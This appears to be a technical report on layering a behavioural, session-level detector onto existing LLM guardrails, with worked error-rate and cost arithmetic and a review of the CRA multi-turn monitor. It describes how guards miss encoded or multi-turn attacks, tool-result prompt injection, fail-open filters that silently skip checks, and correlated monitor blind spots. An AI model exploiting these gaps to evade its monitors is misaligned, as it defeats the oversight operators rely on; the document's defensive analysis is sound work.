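# Adding a behavioural safety detector to the guardrails of a deployed language-model application

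## What each kind of check looks at, and what it returns

Companies that build applications on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually add guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that can allow, flag, change or block a message, a response or an action. Most guardrails assess the wording of one piece of text. A rule-based filter compares the text with fixed patterns, a guard model classifies it under a safety policy, and a moderation API, a vendor's hosted classification service, returns harm categories and scores for it. A behavioural detector examines what a user or a model does over many turns, or the numerical states inside the model while it runs. Adding one to an application that already has the other three is difficult mostly because the four checks examine different things and return different kinds of results.

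### The path of one message

Suppose a customer types "Cancel order 123 and write to me at ana@example.com" to a shop's support assistant. An input check reads the message before the model does, or at the same time. The model then proposes a tool call, which is a request to run a function the application provides, in this case one that cancels orders. A check can inspect this request. The model also reads the result that the tool returns, so an outsider can plant instructions there. After that, the model writes its reply, and an output check reads it.

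Microsoft's Foundry platform supports all four points, under the names user input, tool call, tool response and output. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds another possible stop, where the run pauses until a person approves an action, which in its example is cancelling an order. OpenAI also lets developers choose whether an input check finishes before the model starts or runs alongside it. Running them together saves time but sometimes wastes work, so finishing the check first suits cases where starting the model is costly or risky.

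Checks may not run at every point on this path. In OpenAI's toolkit for agents (models that act through tools), input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully overrides the one on its underlying model. If the agent's violence control covers only user input and output, the other two of the four checkpoints, tool calls and tool responses, are not scanned for violence.

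### Three checks on wording

A rule-based filter checks the characters in a text against a list of banned words or regular expressions (formulas for the shape of a string, such as letters, an @ sign, more letters, a dot), and returns a match or nothing. On the customer's message, an email pattern returns "ana@example.com" and its position, so the application can mask those characters before sending the text to a model hosted elsewhere. The same input always gives the same result, an engineer can look up the rule that fired, and the running time is negligible compared with any model's. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source work in finance, rates such filters effective for email addresses, company terms and known signatures of malicious code, but weak against subtler material, including prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions to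 the model). The email pattern also misses simple variations such as "ana at example dot com".

A guard model is a trained classifier, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe under a policy. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a typical example. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the main version receives the policy and the dialogue so far, then outputs a label for the latest message (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category such as violence or copyright violation. If a customer asks how to collect a refund on somebody else's order, the model might label the message "controversial, non-violent illegal acts".

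The middle label, "controversial", covers content whose harmfulness depends on the setting, so the application has to decide whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. That choice can have a large effect on F1, a score that combines recall (the share of harmful items that a check catches) with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). When the Qwen team tested its 8-billion-parameter model on the Aegis prompts, counting "controversial" as unsafe gave an F1 of 91.4 and counting it as safe gave 76.0. On OpenAI's moderation set, counting it as unsafe gave 68.8 and counting it as safe gave 81.3.

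Guard models are slow for filters, though how slow depends on their design. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed several on one Nvidia A100 processor in *GLiGuard*. Two Qwen3Guard models, which write their verdicts piece by piece, took 421 to 486 milliseconds per text. ShieldGemma, which is several times larger but answers with a single yes or no, took 85 to 314 milliseconds. The team's own small classifier, which reads everything in one pass, took 26 to 73 milliseconds. These timings are not a safe basis for planning another installation, because speed also depends on the serving configuration. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 32.75 milliseconds for one guard under one configuration and 14.3 milliseconds for the same guard under another.

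They are also harder to predict than a rule, because nobody can see which feature of the text produced the label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a guard meant to judge responses on 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful midway and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged the harmful response but not the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. Its median first alarm came 40 tokens (word fragments) before the harm began, so it was in effect judging the prompt.

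Many guards miss harmful intent hidden by ciphers or encodings such as Base64. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards, and the best balanced one on final responses missed 10.6% of the unsafe responses (a recall of 89.4%). It also wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones, which is its false positive rate. Guards with similar F1 scores can have very different false positive rates. *Exstill* (2026) reports one guard that came within a point of a Qwen3Guard model on F1 but flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts, less than half the Qwen model's rate. Benchmarks probably contain more borderline text than a shop's support queue, so live rates may well be lower, but no one can know by how much without measuring them.

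A moderation API does a similar job on the vendor's machines and returns numbers. OpenAI's service reads text and images and gives an overall flag, plus a true-or-false flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories. A sample result in OpenAI's documentation has scores of 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content. The threshold is the cut-off that somebody applies to a score, and the verdict is the resulting decision to allow, flag, escalate to a further check, or block. Lowering a threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

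OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so a cut-off of 0.8 can start behaving differently even if the application hasn't changed. Reliability varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports tests from September 2024 in which the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary over all thresholds where 1 is perfect, was 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Some categories cover only text. When the service receives an image without text, it returns 0 in those categories, which looks like a clean result even though the image was not checked for them.

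These services typically get context wrong. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes an assistant that searches a forensic engineering firm's case files. The violence filter kept cutting off its answers about forklift accidents. OpenAI's service can likewise flag a refusal if it discusses the harm involved.

### Checks on conduct, and on the model's internal states

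Suppose the customer who cancelled order 123 goes on to cancel 124, 125 and 126, each time with a polite, well-formed request. The requests match no patterns, a guard model would probably label each one safe, and the moderation scores stay near zero. A behavioural detector that follows the session can count the consecutive order numbers and return a running score, which rises with each request and crosses a threshold at, say, the sixth.

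Besides tool-call patterns like these, signals drawn from conduct over time include repeated attempts at something the model has already refused, turns that move gradually toward a forbidden subject, and refusals that soften as the user rephrases. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., 2026) adds the timing and regularity of messages, which can distinguish people from bots, and limits on how much data one session may extract. FINOS suggests watching the model's output for signs that it is resisting abuse, since these can reveal an attack in progress even when the input filter let the messages through.

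Counting is quick and repeatable, unlike judging whether a conversation is drifting toward harm, which Vendrell Farreny and colleagues expect will often require another language model to read the history. A behavioural detector does little against a single harmful message on the first turn, and it can't connect an attacker's attempts when each comes from a new account. Its false positives are people with unusual but honest habits, such as a clerk who has twenty orders to cancel.

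An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. It returns a score for each token or for a whole message, and it adds little computation because the model has already produced those numbers. For example, a reply to a request written in code might look innocuous while the probe's score for harmful instructions jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes one streaming safeguard, SCM, as a monitor over partial output that typically relies on light probing of hidden states, and its evaluation counts a text as unsafe if a streaming safeguard flags it at any point. A probe may cover only one message, but it belongs with the behavioural detectors because it reads activations. It typically misses kinds of harm absent from its training examples, and a company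 that rents a model through an API usually can't use one because it has no access to activations.

In this report, a "behavioural-signal firewall" is a behavioural detector in the request path that can block or escalate, rather than only write to a log for analysts. The term is not an established product category. The closest published design is the Generative Application Firewall, an architecture proposed by Vendrell Farreny and colleagues at the security vendor NeuralTrust, who do not report a trial of it. It also covers network traffic, access rights, syntax and the meaning of single messages, and only its context layer is behavioural in this sense.

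### Checks that only watch, and checks that break

Benchmark error rates are a poor guide to error rates in deployment, so a cautious team first runs a new detector in shadow mode, recording its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. Vendors sell similar features. The annotate-only setting in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, available to customers Microsoft approves, returns labels and blocks nothing. In Foundry, this setting is available for models, but the only option for agents is to annotate and block, so a team with an agent has to build its own recording.

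Threshold names are worth checking before they are copied into a configuration. Microsoft's current guardrails page labels the "low" threshold least restrictive, but that setting flags the most content because it covers everything from low severity upward. The older filtering page calls it the strictest.

Checks can also time out or crash. A system fails open if it lets traffic through when a check fails this way, and fails closed if it stops the traffic. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents a fail-open design. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with an ordinary success code, and only an error entry inside the response shows that the filter didn't run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library calls its fail-open default "fail-safe". Under this default, a check that cannot run, for instance because its configuration names a model that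 does not exist, returns the same "not triggered" value as a check that ran and found nothing. The stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead. For agents doing cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed when a review times out.

A detector that accumulates a score can fail without raising an error. If it loses three turns of a conversation, every later score may be too low.

### Why the outputs do not line up

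The table shows what the shop's log might contain when the customer asks to cancel a sixth order in a row. The values are invented.

| Check | What it judged | What it returned | When the verdict was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | characters of one message | no match | before the model started |
| Guard model | latest message, with the dialogue | safe | a fraction of a second later |
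| Moderation API | one text | not flagged; illicit 0.04 | after a network call |
| Detector of conduct | the session | 0.83, up from 0.71 | after five cancellations had gone through |
| Activation probe | each token of the reply | highest score 0.22 | while the model was writing |

The 0.83 is for a session and the 0.04 is for a message, so they do not contradict each other, and their average would be meaningless. An account-level detector would add another unit, with a verdict that covers several sessions.

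Even among checks on wording, the scales differ. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists four common services: Detoxify returns probabilities, Perspective returns scores for attributes such as insult, OpenAI returns category labels or flags, and Azure assigns severity levels. Azure's severities run from 0 to 7, according to *Azure Content Safety*, Mozilla's documentation for an adapter to the service. An Azure score of 5 measures how bad the content is, while an OpenAI score of 0.95 is the model's confidence that the content falls in the category. Very mild hate speech can therefore score high on OpenAI's scale and low on Azure's.

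Guard models also differ in the categories they check for. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guard models over 257,210 sentences that none of four training-data filters had flagged. Each guard marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. Agreement between two of the guards was substantial. The outlier was Llama Guard, whose fourteen categories come from Meta's usage policy and lean toward privacy and intellectual property. Some of this disagreement is error, but some of it comes from differences between the policies the guards apply.

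Differences in timing between the checks are the hardest to engineer around. Most guard models need the complete response, and OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the full text has been generated, when the user may have already read it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that classifies each token as it appears. A behavioural detector can return a score on every turn, but the score means little until several turns have passed. When it crosses the threshold, it flags earlier messages that the other checks approved and the model has already answered.

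Anyone adding such a detector therefore has to decide the order in which the checks run and which of them may make the model wait. They also have to resolve the conflict in the table by deciding whether a session score of 0.83 overrides a "safe" verdict from the guard model, and whether to block the message, the session or the account. Finally, they have to consider the expense, the delay and the number of harmless customers blocked, especially where the new check repeats an existing check's work.

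## A worked example: what one more detector does to errors and cost

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot that receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented. The shop's existing stack consists of a rule-based filter, a guard model and a moderation API, and it blocks a message if any of the three flags it. The stack as a whole has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The shop is considering adding a behavioural detector with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%.

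The new detector is worse than the stack on both measures. It might still be worth adding, because a weak detector that catches what the others miss can help more than a strong one that catches what they already catch.

### Block if either flags, or only if both do

On its own, the stack catches 800 harmful messages a day and misses 200. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 1%.

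To predict how the stack and the new detector will perform together, we assume for now that their errors are independent. Among harmful messages, the new detector is then equally likely to miss a message whether or not the stack missed it, and the same goes for false alarms among harmless messages. We can therefore multiply the probabilities. For example, both checks miss a harmful message with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so 80 of the 1,000 get past both. The same multiplication gives the rest of the table.

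| Which check flags | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 480 | 200 | 71% |
| Existing stack only | 320 | 9,790 | 3.2% |
| New detector only | 120 | 19,780 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 80 | 969,230 | 0.008% |

Under the OR rule (block if any detector flags), the shop blocks the messages in the first three rows. Recall rises to 92%, and false blocks rise from 9,990 to about 29,770. The new detector catches 120 more harmful messages and blocks about 19,780 more harmless ones, or roughly 165 for each extra harmful message caught.

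The shop has to judge, beyond the statistics, whether 165 false blocks for each additional harmful message caught is acceptable. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared this kind of choice to a court weighing the conviction of an innocent man against the acquittal of a guilty one, and left the balance to the investigator. If "harmful" mostly means rude jokes, 165 is far too many. If it means strangers extracting customers' addresses, the shop might accept it. The number of false blocks also doesn't show how many people are affected. Behavioural false positives tend to fall repeatedly on the same unusual users, so 19,780 false blocks could affect 19,780 customers once each or about 500 busy clerks forty times each.

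Under the AND rule (block only if all detectors flag), the shop blocks only the messages in the first row. False blocks fall to about 200 a day, and recall falls to 48%. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, recommend AND for rare conditions, where false positives are the main source of error. For the shop, though, AND would let through 320 harmful messages a day that its existing stack blocks. AND suits heavier penalties better, so a shop could reasonably require both checks to flag before it closes an account.

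### Why most blocks are wrong

Only 7.4% of the messages that the existing stack blocks are harmful (800 of 10,790), although it wrongly blocks just 1% of harmless messages. With the OR rule, the figure drops to 3.0%. Both figures are low because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is low. A small error rate on 999,000 harmless messages produces far more flags than a good catch rate on 1,000 harmful ones.

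In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. He then considers a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching ten records. Even if a detector flags all 20 of those records, its false alarm rate must be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate is much higher, he expects the security officer to learn to ignore the alarms.

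The result therefore depends heavily on the invented 0.1% rate of malicious queries. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, puts the rate in real deployments at roughly 8%. At that rate, the same OR rule would add 9,600 catches and about 18,200 false blocks, fewer than two per catch. A support bot probably sees less abuse than a general-purpose chatbot, but a team that doesn't know its own rate to within a factor of ten can't tell whether the new detector is worth adding.

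### When both checks miss the same messages

Assuming independence makes the arithmetic easy, but the assumption is probably wrong here. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly make it, partly because test makers do not usually report how their tests depend on each other. Vendors of guard models rarely report this either. Some harmful messages are blatant and trip every check, while others are subtle and trip none. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that, in this situation, the second test does better than its average on cases the first test caught and worse on cases the first test missed.

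Suppose the shop's new detector catches only 20% of the messages that the stack misses. It then adds 40 catches instead of 120. Its overall recall can still be 60%, because it can catch those 40 plus 560 of the 800 messages that the stack already catches. The shop could not see this difference from the detector's advertised figures. The number of extra false blocks has not changed, so there are now about 495 of them for each extra catch instead of 165.

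With a recall of 60%, the new detector could add any number of catches from 0 to 200. Its 600 catches could all be ones the stack already makes, or they could include everything the stack misses. Overall recall is therefore a poor substitute for the detector's catch rate on the stack's misses, which is the figure to ask for.

The more the new detector's false alarms overlap with the stack's, the fewer false blocks it adds. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which combined classifiers under an OR rule, points out that the joint false alarm rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates. For the shop, that is between 2% and 3%. If the new detector flagged every harmless message that the stack flags, it would add only 9,990 false blocks instead of 19,780.

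*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much real checks overlap by running 174 pattern rules and four judges (language models prompted to give a verdict) on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed about 75 actions and one judge missed 59. Only 7 actions got past both, close to the number expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 59 actions had 29 misses in common, compared with about 6 if their misses were independent. By these counts, a judge with 89% overall recall caught about 91% of what the rules missed, but only 51% of what another judge missed.

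Better accuracy did not reliably help either. Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught nothing that panels of three judges had let through. A blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the harmful actions on its own, caught nine of the panels' misses, summed over four panels. These results come from a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the checks. Yang also notes that the data did not establish independence between rules and judges, only that no overlap showed up. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a domain they were not written for, so even a fully independent check with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner misses.

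A behavioural detector that counts order numbers probably resembles Yang's rules, and one that asks a language model to read the transcript probably resembles a second judge. Detectors that read different data can still make the same mistakes. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, three of which read the protected model's internal states. In 15 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

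Karne's comparison is also fairer than the one made so far for the shop, because it compares monitors at the same false positive rate. Adding a detector under an OR rule raises that rate, and the shop could have accepted the same increase by loosening the old stack's thresholds instead. With each monitor's threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the best pair cut the number of harmful requests let through from 153 to 108 out of 344, but its false positive rate rose to 1.8%. The best single monitor, loosened to the same rate, let 116 through. When Karne held every combination to 1%, no OR pair beat the best single monitor.

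The shop should therefore compare its OR rule with the existing stack loosened to a 2.98% false positive rate. If loosening alone would lift recall from 80% to 90%, the new detector adds two percentage points of recall, not twelve. Alternatively, the shop could hold the total false positive rate at 1% and tighten both the stack and the new detector. The simplest safe way is to divide the 1% by the number of detectors, as the shift-detection paper describes, so that each runs at 0.5%. Both would then catch less, by an amount that depends on their scores.

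The overlap is tedious to measure, but the shop can do it by running the new detector in shadow mode and having people label a random sample of the messages that only it flags. In a sample of 2,000, they would find about 12 harmful messages if errors were independent, and about 4 if the detector caught only 20% of the stack's misses. A sample of 200 would usually contain one or none in either case, which is too few to tell the two cases apart.

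### Sending the doubtful messages to a slower judge

The shop can escalate flagged messages instead of blocking them all. Suppose it has access to a slower judge, perhaps a large language model that reads the whole conversation, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Running the judge on all traffic would wrongly block about 50,000 messages a day, which is far too many. But the shop can let the existing stack block as before and send the judge only the messages that the new detector alone flags, about 19,900 a day.

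Assuming independent errors again, the judge blocks 108 of the 120 harmful messages it sees and about 989 of the 19,780 harmless ones. That is roughly nine false blocks for each additional harmful message caught, down from 165, and the judge runs on 2% of traffic.

Medicine has long used this arrangement. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on testing for neglected tropical diseases, describes a sensitive first test followed by a more specific one for those who test positive, and argues that the second test can be expensive because few people need it. The recalls of the two stages multiply, as do their false positive rates, so the new detector and the judge together have a recall of 54% (0.6 × 0.9) and a false positive rate of 0.1% (0.02 × 0.05).

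There is no particular reason to reserve the judge for the new detector's flags. The next table compares some alternatives, all assuming independent errors.

| Arrangement | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Messages sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stack alone | 800 | 9,990 | 0 |
| OR rule, no judge | 920 | 29,770 | 0 |
| Stack blocks; judge decides on the new detector's extra flags | 908 | 10,979 | 19,900 |
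| Block if both flag; judge decides if only one does | 876 | 1,678 | 30,010 |
| Judge decides on every flag | 828 | 1,489 | 30,690 |

Blocking when both flag and escalating when only one does catches more than the existing stack and cuts false blocks to about a sixth. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives theoretical support for this kind of rule. It proves that when a rule may answer "undecided", an optimal one needs only two cut-offs on a single measure of the evidence, with the undecided cases in between. An optimal rule here leaves as few cases undecided as possible while keeping both kinds of error under chosen limits.

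In practice the gain would be smaller. The judge may make the same mistakes as the guard model, as Yang's judges often did. For example, both might classify a case file about forklift accidents as violent. Even if the judge wrongly blocked half of the harmless messages that only the stack had flagged, total false blocks would be about 6,100, still well below 9,990. It would be worse if the judge missed the same harmful messages as the stack, because it would then clear the messages that the new detector was added to catch.

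An escalation also counts as a catch only if something downstream deals with it. One of Yang's judges answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Vendors' figures for detectors that can escalate may also depend on how escalations were counted.

### What order saves, and what it doesn't

The order of the checks has not mattered so far, because two checks under an OR rule block the same messages whichever runs first. The order affects only the cost of running them.

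Suppose three independent checks cost 1, 10 and 100 units per message, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and block 0.5%, 1% and 1% of the traffic they see. They run in sequence until one blocks the message. The expected cost is lowest when they run in increasing order of cost divided by block probability, a classic result restated in Ünlüyurt's (2025) review, *Sequential testing problem*. Here the ratios are 200, 1,000 and 10,000, so the cheapest check goes first.

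Checks should run in order of their ratio of cost to block probability, lowest first. For two neighbouring checks, A and B, running A first saves B's cost whenever A blocks, and running B first saves A's cost whenever B blocks. A should therefore go first if A's block probability times B's cost is larger than B's block probability times A's cost, which means A has the lower ratio. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring pairs that are out of order produces the full ranking. The cheapest check does not always go first, because it may rarely block anything. A check that costs 1 but blocks only one message in 10,000 has a ratio of 10,000, so it should run after one that costs 10 and blocks 1%, which has a ratio of 1,000.

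The ordering rule is correct but saves almost nothing. The expected cost per message is 1 + 0.995 × 10 + 0.995 × 0.99 × 100, or about 109.5 units, in the best order and about 110.9 in the worst. For a million messages, that is $1,095 a day instead of $1,109. The saving is small because nearly all messages are harmless and go through every check, and only the few that get blocked can stop early.

Ünlüyurt reports that finding the cheapest order is NP-complete when the checks' results depend on each other, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of checks grows. With three checks, the shop has only six possible orders and can calculate the cost of each from a day's logs.

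The large savings come from letting the cheap check clear messages as well as block them. If it clears 90% of messages, only 10% go on to the checks that cost 10 and 100 units, and the expected cost falls to about 1 + 0.1 × 110 = 12 units, or $120 a day. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a cheap check settles most items and passes the rest to a costlier one. The order that saved 1% also ran these checks in sequence, but the cheap one settled only 0.5% of messages.

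Letting the first check clear a message without running the others changes the errors as well as the cost. Stopping after a block adds no errors, because the OR rule would block the message anyway, but a message that the first check wrongly clears never reaches the checks that might have caught it. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about testing patients in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*. A first test with poor sensitivity lowers the sensitivity of the whole sequence, however good the second test is.

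Suppose the cheap check wrongly clears 100 of the shop's 1,000 harmful messages. Only 100 of its 900,000 clearances are then mistakes, an accuracy of 99.99%. That figure is high because harmful messages are rare, which is also why blocks look inaccurate. Yet no later check can lift the chain's recall above 90%. If the later checks were the stack and the new detector under the OR rule, their 920 catches would fall to 828, which wipes out most of the 120 that the new detector had added.

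Early clearing is especially risky for a behavioural detector. A check that evaluates messages one at a time may clear a whole run of polite cancellations, and if cleared messages skip the behavioural detector, it never counts them. The shop can avoid this by letting that check exempt a message from the compute-heavy text classifiers while still adding the message to the session's history.

### Delay

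Running the checks in parallel reduces delay but costs slightly more. Suppose the three checks take 5, 40 and 300 milliseconds. A harmless message waits 345 milliseconds if they run in sequence and 300 if they run in parallel. In parallel, the shop pays for all three checks every time, which raises the cost from 109.5 units to 111, or about 1%. This saves 45 milliseconds on nearly every message, and it would save much more if the three checks were about equally slow. Böttcher and colleagues likewise suggest parallel testing where each medical test takes a long time to process, even though it uses more tests.

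A parallel run can stop at the first flag, but it can't approve a message until the last check has finished. A cascade can approve a message as soon as an early check clears it. If the first check clears 90% of messages in 5 milliseconds and the rest go through all three checks, the average wait is about 39 milliseconds, but one message in ten waits 345 milliseconds.

If the escalation judge takes two seconds and checks 2% of messages, it adds an average of only 40 milliseconds per message. But almost 20,000 people a day wait the full two seconds, and with the invented numbers used here, more than 99% of them have done nothing wrong.

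### Combining scores instead of verdicts

Combining detectors with OR or AND uses only their verdicts and discards their scores. With a threshold of 0.5, a guard model's score of 0.49 becomes the same "allow" as a score of 0.01. A better rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any limit on the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, flagging cases whose ratio exceeds a cut-off catches the most harmful cases. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms.

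The shop's first table already contains four such ratios. A flag from both checks is 2,400 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. A flag from only the stack is about 33 times as common, a flag from only the new detector about 6 times, and no flag about a twelfth as common. If the checks give only yes-or-no verdicts, lowering the cut-off from the top produces a rule that requires flags from both checks (AND), then one that requires a flag from the stack, then one that requires a flag from either (OR). Any rule in between has to decide some cases at random.

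Suppose a message's guard score is 8 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones, and its session score is 5 times as common. Both scores are just under their thresholds, so the OR rule allows the message. If the scores are independent, their ratios multiply to 40, yet the OR rule blocks thousands of other messages whose ratio averages 6. A rule based on the combined ratio would block this message and allow those, and it would catch more harmful messages at the same false positive rate.

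Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, used the lemma to find the best way to combine yes-or-no classifiers. They proved that OR and AND always belong to the optimal set when errors are independent, but neither has to when errors are dependent. In one of their examples, a case that only the first classifier flags is more likely to be positive than a case that both flag. The best strict rule therefore treats the second classifier's flag as evidence that the case is negative, even though that classifier is better than chance on its own. They also show that the method becomes harder to apply as classifiers are added. Five classifiers give 32 combinations of verdicts to estimate and ten give 1,024, many of which will hardly ever occur in the data.

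A more practical route is a single risk score, the probability that a message is harmful given all the detectors' outputs. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, showed that such a score is optimal at every false positive rate, and that ordinary regression on yes-or-no outcomes can supply the weights, at least in large samples. Regression can also combine a session score with a message score despite their different units, because it learns how much weight to give each.

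If 0.1% of messages are harmful, labelling 10,000 random messages yields about ten harmful ones, far too few to fit weights for several detectors. The shop would have to oversample messages that at least one check had flagged, correct for the oversampling, and refit the weights whenever a vendor changed its model. For many teams, the two-cut-off rule with a judge for scores in between is probably as close to the optimum as their labels allow.

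## A monitor that follows the whole conversation, added beside per-message filters

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built and tested a system similar to the shop's imaginary behavioural detector. Their Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) framework scores a whole session and is designed to run alongside existing per-message filters.

CRA is for sessions that break a policy as a whole although no single turn reaches the per-message filter's threshold. The paper's definition also requires that a scorer that reads the history as well would reach its own threshold. Besides refusals that soften and gradual changes of subject, the paper lists forbidden requests split into harmless-looking parts, small facts about a person collected until they form a profile, and false instructions planted early in the history that influence later replies.

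Several other research groups have built detectors for the same problem. *SpecGuard* (2026), which proposes its own detector, describes SafeDream, which accumulates a learned safety estimate across turns, and TurnGate, which looks for the earliest turn at which all the pieces of a harmful capability are in place. CRA, another of these detectors, is the most useful here because its paper explains how to add it to an existing moderation system.

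### Three running scores

After each turn, CRA updates three numbers. The first, semantic drift, measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. A small encoder turns the user's stated purpose and a summary of the conversation at turn t into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The drift is S1(t) = 1 − cos(e0, et), where e0 is the embedding of the stated purpose and et is the embedding of the summary. It is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and about 1 when the texts are unrelated. A customer who moves from delivery times to tax law would score near 1, even if the reason is innocent.

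The second number, information accumulation, measures how complete a picture the model's replies have given of each person or organisation. Name-recognition software picks out these entities. Each attribute revealed adds a weight that depends on its sensitivity: 0.05 if public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For entity k, w is the weight revealed so far and a is the share of its listed attributes revealed. The score is

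S2(t) = Σ w(k) · a(k)² / Σ w_max(k),

where w_max is the weight if everything about the entity came out. Squaring the share makes the last few facts count most.

Suppose the list for a person has six attributes: name and employer (public), role (internal), location and schedule (confidential), and contact details (restricted). Once the replies have revealed name, employer and role, the weight is 0.20, the share is a half, and the score is 0.05. Revealing location and schedule raises the score to 0.44, and revealing contact details raises it to 1. However, the sums appear to run over every entity named so far. If they do, a complete profile of one person scores only about 0.09 in a session that also names ten other people.

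The third number, the compliance gradient, tracks whether the model is refusing less often. The software marks each reply 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, fits a straight line through the marks in a sliding window of six turns, and reverses the sign of the slope. Three refusals followed by three compliant answers give a slope of −0.26, so S3 is 0.26. At one point the written definition codes a compliant reply as 1, which would reverse the sign, so anyone implementing it should code refusals as 1. According to the paper, the signal also needs a full window of turns after the refusals start to soften, so it can't give an early warning in a short chat.

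The reference version detects refusals by keyword. Its labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on 11.5% of 200 stretches of conversation. The authors kept the keywords so that others could reproduce the results, but they recommend a trained classifier for real traffic.

### From three scores to an intervention

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. CRA first puts them on a common scale by halving the drift and passing the compliance gradient through a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The default weights are 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for accumulated information and 0.20 for the compliance gradient, and the default warning level is 0.45.

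These defaults favour the risk of disclosing something about an entity. A complete change of subject adds about 0.175 to the combined score, and the steepest possible fall in refusals adds at most 0.20. Together they reach about 0.375, which can't trigger a warning unless the replies have also disclosed something about an entity. The paper recommends that teams set the weights for their own application, and suggests more weight on the compliance gradient for a customer-facing assistant like the shop's.

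When the score crosses the threshold, the recommended first response is to warn the user and ask what they are trying to do. The next step is to add friction, such as an extra confirmation, a fresh login or access to fewer documents. The application can then route the session to a more conservative model or a stricter system prompt. It ends the session and writes an audit record only if the risk persists. This sequence suits a noisy detector because a false alarm at the first step only means that a customer has to answer one question.

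CRA-Net, the proposed alternative to the weighted sum, is a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters that reads the signals turn by turn. Its inputs also include the length of each reply, the number of newly named entities, and the existing per-message filter's score for the turn. The filter's score lets the network learn when the filter is reliable. It also makes the new detector depend on the old one, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

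### How well it separated harmful sessions from harmless ones

Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 sessions of eight user turns each. Half were harmful overall, and each of these had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and of the same length, so that a detector could not succeed by counting turns. They trained on 720 sessions, used 240 to set thresholds and tested on the remaining 240.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common harm is, so it is good for comparing detectors, but it gives little indication of how many customers a given threshold would block.

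The weighted sum scored 0.598 overall, not much better than guessing. At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful sessions, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins. It was nearly perfect on requests broken into parts (0.985) and softened refusals (1.000), but far worse than chance on accumulated facts about people (0.159). The harmless twins in that last group discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the name recogniser found more entities in them than in the harmful sessions about fictional people.

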